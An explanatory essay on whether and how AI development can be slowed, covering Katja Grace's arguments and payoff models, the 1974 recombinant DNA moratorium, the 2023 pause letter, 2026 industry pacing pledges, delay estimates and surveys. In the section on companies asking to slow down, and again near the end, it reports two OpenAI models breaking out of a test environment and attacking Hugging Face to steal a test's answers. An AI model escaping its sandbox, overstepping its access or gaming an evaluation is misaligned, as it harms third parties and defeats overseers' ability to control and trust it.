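Chip inspectors are useful only if governments are willing to limit AI. For years, many people who feared an AI catastrophe assumed that no government would, so they worked only on making AI safe. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued that they had dismissed delay too quickly. She had spent months asking people why they weren't trying to slow AI down.

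### Reasons for dismissing delay

Many who answered feared that a campaign would mainly slow the United States and its more careful companies, letting someone more reckless build dangerous AI first. They thought coordinating the whole world was hopeless, and worried about making enemies of capability researchers. Others expected a campaign to gain a couple of years at most, or thought regulators would understand too little to write useful rules.

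Grace replied that people hold back valuable technologies all the time. Her examples include nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Many countries avoid editing the genes of human embryos even though no treaty requires them to, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

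Her list is good evidence that societies can delay a technology, but not that the delay does any good. The ban on vaccine trials may have led to many deaths. For several of the technologies, regulators could also refuse permission before anyone started, but no regulator had that power over AI. Few of the technologies offered their developers as much money or military power as AI does. Nuclear weapons did offer military power, and governments raced to build them before agreeing to limit their spread.

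Grace also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In her simplest game, each of two players can pay 1 to build, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, so both build. She then added a 50% chance, if anyone builds, of a disaster in which each player loses 10. If the rival builds, building is worth −6 and holding back −10. If the rival holds back, building is worth −1 and holding back 0. Each player now does best by copying the other, as companies do in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

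With these payoffs, copying is best whenever the chance of disaster is between 45% and 90%. Below 45% both players build, and above 90% neither does. Grace made the numbers up, and the lower limit depends heavily on how bad the disaster is. If each player lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the limit would fall to about 8%. Whether a 10% risk of extinction is enough to stop a race therefore depends on how much worse the players think extinction is than losing the race.

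In another of Grace's models, an unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each side's safety work also helps the other. Even a player whose rival is racing does best by working only on safety. That player is certain to lose the race, but the rival's AI will be half as safe as it could be instead of not safe at all. Grace didn't trust these models to give the right answer, but used them to show that the case for racing isn't obvious.

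She thought ignorant regulators were less of a problem than people feared, since badly designed rules routinely slow things down. Such rules can slow AI overall, but they could also slow safety research, or slow careful companies more than reckless ones. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would achieve a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence. She tentatively favoured trying to slow AI. Her main complaint was that people willing to attempt the enormous task of aligning a superintelligence gave up on delay at the first obstacle.

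### The recombinant DNA moratorium

One of Grace's examples resembles an AI pause more than the others do, because the researchers imposed it on themselves. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science*. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Berg's group feared that these bacteria might escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from cancer viruses. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger, and laboratories generally complied.

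In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories. Some also required bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few remained forbidden. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976 and began to relax them in 1979.

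Delay and safety research worked together here. Roy Curtiss's laboratory used the pause to develop a weakened strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Later tests in mice found that bacteria carrying the DNA of a cancer virus were much less infectious than the virus itself. The pause had a clear scope and purpose, so scientists knew what would end it.

AI researchers have also warned about their own field, but they have much less power to stop the work. The biologists worked mostly in universities, and a public funder could withdraw their grants. A laboratory that waited seven months might lose credit for a discovery, but it didn't lose customers. Genentech, the first successful genetic engineering company, was founded in 1976, when the rules were already coming into force. AI companies began to discuss a pause after they had investors, competitors and hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

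The biologists could also test their fears safely on a small scale, for example by checking in mice whether a bacterium was infectious. Tests on today's AI, by contrast, may reveal little about a much more capable system. Asilomar is therefore fairly good evidence that a small research community can postpone specified experiments for some months, but weak evidence that competing companies can hold back for years.

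### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 30,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

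Neither happened, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. But he criticised the letter, and nothing suggests that he had changed his plans because of it. Someone who looked only at what OpenAI did in those months could credit the campaign with a delay that would have happened anyway.

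Governments paid far more attention to AI that year. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and in November 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. None of these measures slowed developers down, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The letter may have contributed to these measures, but so may ChatGPT, which had made millions of people aware of AI a few months before the letter.

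Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that nobody would have known what to do with the time, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Ord called this reason for waiting nearsightedness. It applies less to developing what companies and governments now lack: trained researchers, institutions and ways to verify an agreement.

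### AI companies ask for help to slow down

By the summer of 2026, some of the strongest calls for a way to slow down came from inside AI companies. On 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fortune (2026), they reported that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

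Quartz (2026) quotes Favaro and Clark as saying that it would be good "to have the option" to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. This is less than the industry-wide pause that Fortune said they called for. They also wrote, in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced companies near the frontier, in several countries, to agree to it.

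In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to back international work on the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

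A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. All signed as individuals, and none promised to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause later, rather than a pause now.

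OpenAI went further in August, when it paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, Pachocki called for the whole industry to slow down, according to Constantin (2026) in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. A few days later, Altman talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. By then OpenAI had also launched GPT-6 Astra. The launch shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a company has slowed down, since OpenAI may have trained the model before the pause.

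Amodei's essay, also from September, makes the most direct claim about what delay would achieve. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities and they used that time for alignment. He thinks researchers could now use the time well because current models provide a wealth of information about how AI goes wrong. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

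Amodei's claim about a year or two is a judgement by someone with unusually good information and a large financial interest. In Gan's model, a year of early pausing also has a large effect, but only because he fitted the model to a similar judgement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei, arguing in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks it probably requires an international agreement.

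### What companies and governments have agreed to

As of early December 2026, no law or treaty limited how fast leading companies could advance AI. The closest the US government came was holding back particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These binding orders delayed customers' access to finished models, but a company can still use its best model for research while customers wait.

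On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and audits and vaguely mentions possible future laws. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

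The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, made a non-binding appeal for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

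| Measure | Legally binding | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| US restrictions on particular models, summer 2026 | Yes | None directly, since they delayed only releases |
| OpenAI's training pause, August | No | Unknown |
| White House Accord, September | No | No limit |
| Paris Call, November | No | No limit |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November | No | 14 days for each new frontier model |

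American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. The sponsors of three of them described the summer's incidents as a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). But according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the state laws cover areas such as transparency and audits. The federal bill it describes would also have auditors judge whether a company's precautions against catastrophe are adequate, though under the draft the company would not have to follow their advice.

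A stricter federal law may have to wait for the next Congress. An article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reports that many senior Democrats saw no advantage in proposing legislation until then, when the party expected to control the House again. Democrats are also divided. In June, one senior Democrat called for a freeze on data centre construction, while moderates want to keep building to stay ahead of China.

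Anthropic's pledges are the most specific so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research on improving future models. He recommended that a law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

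Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much these measures would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher and of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay of the superhuman AI researcher | Delay of AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for each new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days' wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

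By the same model, postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of very uncertain estimates. The figures for waiting periods are based on companies applying them throughout the takeoff period. If only Anthropic waits, a rival close behind could reach the milestones first.

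Häggström was almost speechless at the offer. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's position to proposing to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. Even if six more generations of models remained and each were delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

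These events partly test Grace's guess about convincing the leaders of AI companies. By autumn, the head of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist had publicly called for slower progress, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was discussing a joint pause, but the measurable result was a few weeks of voluntary delay. Her guess may still prove right, since not every leader agrees and only a few months have passed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman explaining three possible pacing methods to staff, and expresses doubt that all the developers would easily agree on one.

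A government may find it easier to get a pause in one field of research. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Stalls at $50BN, a Fifth Below Its Own Target* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography. Like Berg's group, the agency asked for specific work to stop because of a specific danger. It would be much harder to agree on where to stop research that makes AI more capable in general.

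### Objections to slowing down

Even people who favour pacing worry about losing the lead. Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would respond to the same rivalry by pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The risk depends on how quickly China could catch up during the talks, and on whether it would respond to the pause by negotiating or by trying to get ahead.

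Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that the real danger is a few companies controlling AI, not AI itself, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026). Willison describes a July letter with a similar argument, signed by 235 companies including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. They wrote that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in models they can download.

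This is a serious objection to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or that let a few approved developers continue while everyone else stops. It is weaker against a limit on the most capable systems, which restricts the leaders first and gives others time to catch up. Open models also make a later slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. But an agreement strict enough to prevent this would give governments extensive control over computing, which would also concentrate power.

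Delay could also mean losing large benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow down, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Grace thought that narrower AI systems could provide much of the medical progress without the danger. That would make a delay easier to accept, provided the rules exempted such systems.

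Critics also accuse the companies of acting out of self-interest. Fortune noted that Anthropic published its June warning as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises how powerful it is. A limit shared by all companies could protect the leaders from competition. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

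Some of what Amodei asks for is hard to explain as an attempt to protect Anthropic. A company that wanted protection would probably seek a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both provisions, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him. Mowshowitz objects instead that Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which pushes others to race too. Anthropic chose 14 days although Amodei recommends 60 to 90, which suggests that competition limits what it will do alone. But a company can benefit from a proposal that is also good for everyone else, so Anthropic's motive doesn't settle whether pacing would work.

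### Surveys of researchers and the public

The largest survey to ask about both routes is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues. In autumn 2023, they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They asked which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

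About 35% of the researchers surveyed chose slower AI progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. On a separate question, 70% said society should prioritise safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. If the same group answered both questions, at least a third of them wanted more safety research but did not choose slower progress.

Safety research was therefore clearly the more popular route among AI researchers in 2023, but this doesn't make it the more effective one. The question about safety research included no trade-off, and many people will support more of a good thing when they don't have to choose what to give up for it. Slower progress could affect the respondents' own careers. The assumption that all projects would slow equally removed the main objection to delay, so support for slowing one country or company alone would probably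 have been lower.

Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part, so the small difference between the numbers wanting faster and slower progress could easily disappear if people with one view were more likely to answer. The much larger majority for safety research is more reliable. Opinions may also have changed since, especially after the incidents of 2026. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* can't be used to measure that change, because the signers were self-selected. Some people who agreed may not have signed because they feared for their jobs, and nearly a quarter of those on the first day's list withheld their names.

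The American public seems more willing to slow down than the researchers were, though the wording of the question affects how willing people say they are. After the 2023 letter, the polling firm YouGov asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and some versions of the question mentioned that technology leaders had called for one. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, then described a pause more neutrally. In 2025, Gallup asked about keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

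| Who answered | Question | For a slower pace, a pause or rules | For a faster pace, or against a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Preferred speed of progress | 35% | 38% |
| US adults, YouGov, 2023 | Six-month pause | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| US adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Pause, more neutral wording | 51% | 25% |
| US adults, Gallup, 2025 | Rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |

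Support for a pause was seven to ten percentage points lower with the more neutral wording, but still about twice as high as opposition. Gallup's 80% is not directly comparable, because people who care mainly about their personal data could choose the same answer as people who fear extinction. Gallup's respondents in that 80% accepted slower progress in exchange for rules, which is different from wanting a delay for its own sake.

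None of these questions asked people to choose between delaying AI and paying for more safety research. They also don't measure how much people care. Someone may favour a pause in a poll but never vote on the issue, while a company that stands to lose billions from a pause will spend heavily to prevent it. The polls suggest that public opposition is not the main obstacle to a slowdown, but they can't be used to predict whether a legislature will impose one or how long it would last.

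### How much delay a campaign can claim

To calculate months of delay per dollar, a campaigner would have to know what would have happened without the campaign, which is hard to establish even for the events of 2026. Campaigners had warned about AI for years, but OpenAI paused training after one of its own models escaped from a test environment. Earlier warnings may have persuaded its leaders to take the escape seriously. They might also have paused anyway, because a model that attacks other companies is a legal and commercial problem too.

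Campaigns also overlap. If ten groups ask for the same law and it passes, each can claim the whole delay, although some of them may have made no difference. A campaign that fails this year may help a law pass three years later. A slowdown can also turn out much shorter in practice than its stated length, as Lifland's estimate for the six-week pretraining delay suggests.

A rough calculation shows that the delay a campaign gains depends heavily on the missing number, which is how much the campaign raises a law's chance of passing. Suppose a group spends $50 million to promote a law with a 60-to-90-day waiting period. In Lifland's model, that law would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months. If the campaign raises the chance of the law passing from 20% to 30%, it gains six days of delay on average. If it raises the chance by only one percentage point, it gains about 15 hours.

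The same money would increase this year's expected funding for AI safety by 2.7%. If research grew in proportion, with two years left and the field growing by 25% a year, that would be equivalent to about 16 days of delay. The campaign would therefore have to raise the law's chance of passing by about 26 percentage points to match it. A shortage of researchers or a stricter law would lower that figure. Nobody has observed how much the campaign would change the law's chance of passing, so a campaigner who assumes a large change and a sceptic who assumes a small one can both use this calculation to support their view.

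Campaigners could measure parts of the process better. For example, they could brief a randomly chosen half of the legislators who have taken no position, then compare how the two halves vote. This would show whether the briefings change votes and what each changed vote costs. It wouldn't show how many votes it takes to pass a law, or how much the law would delay AI.
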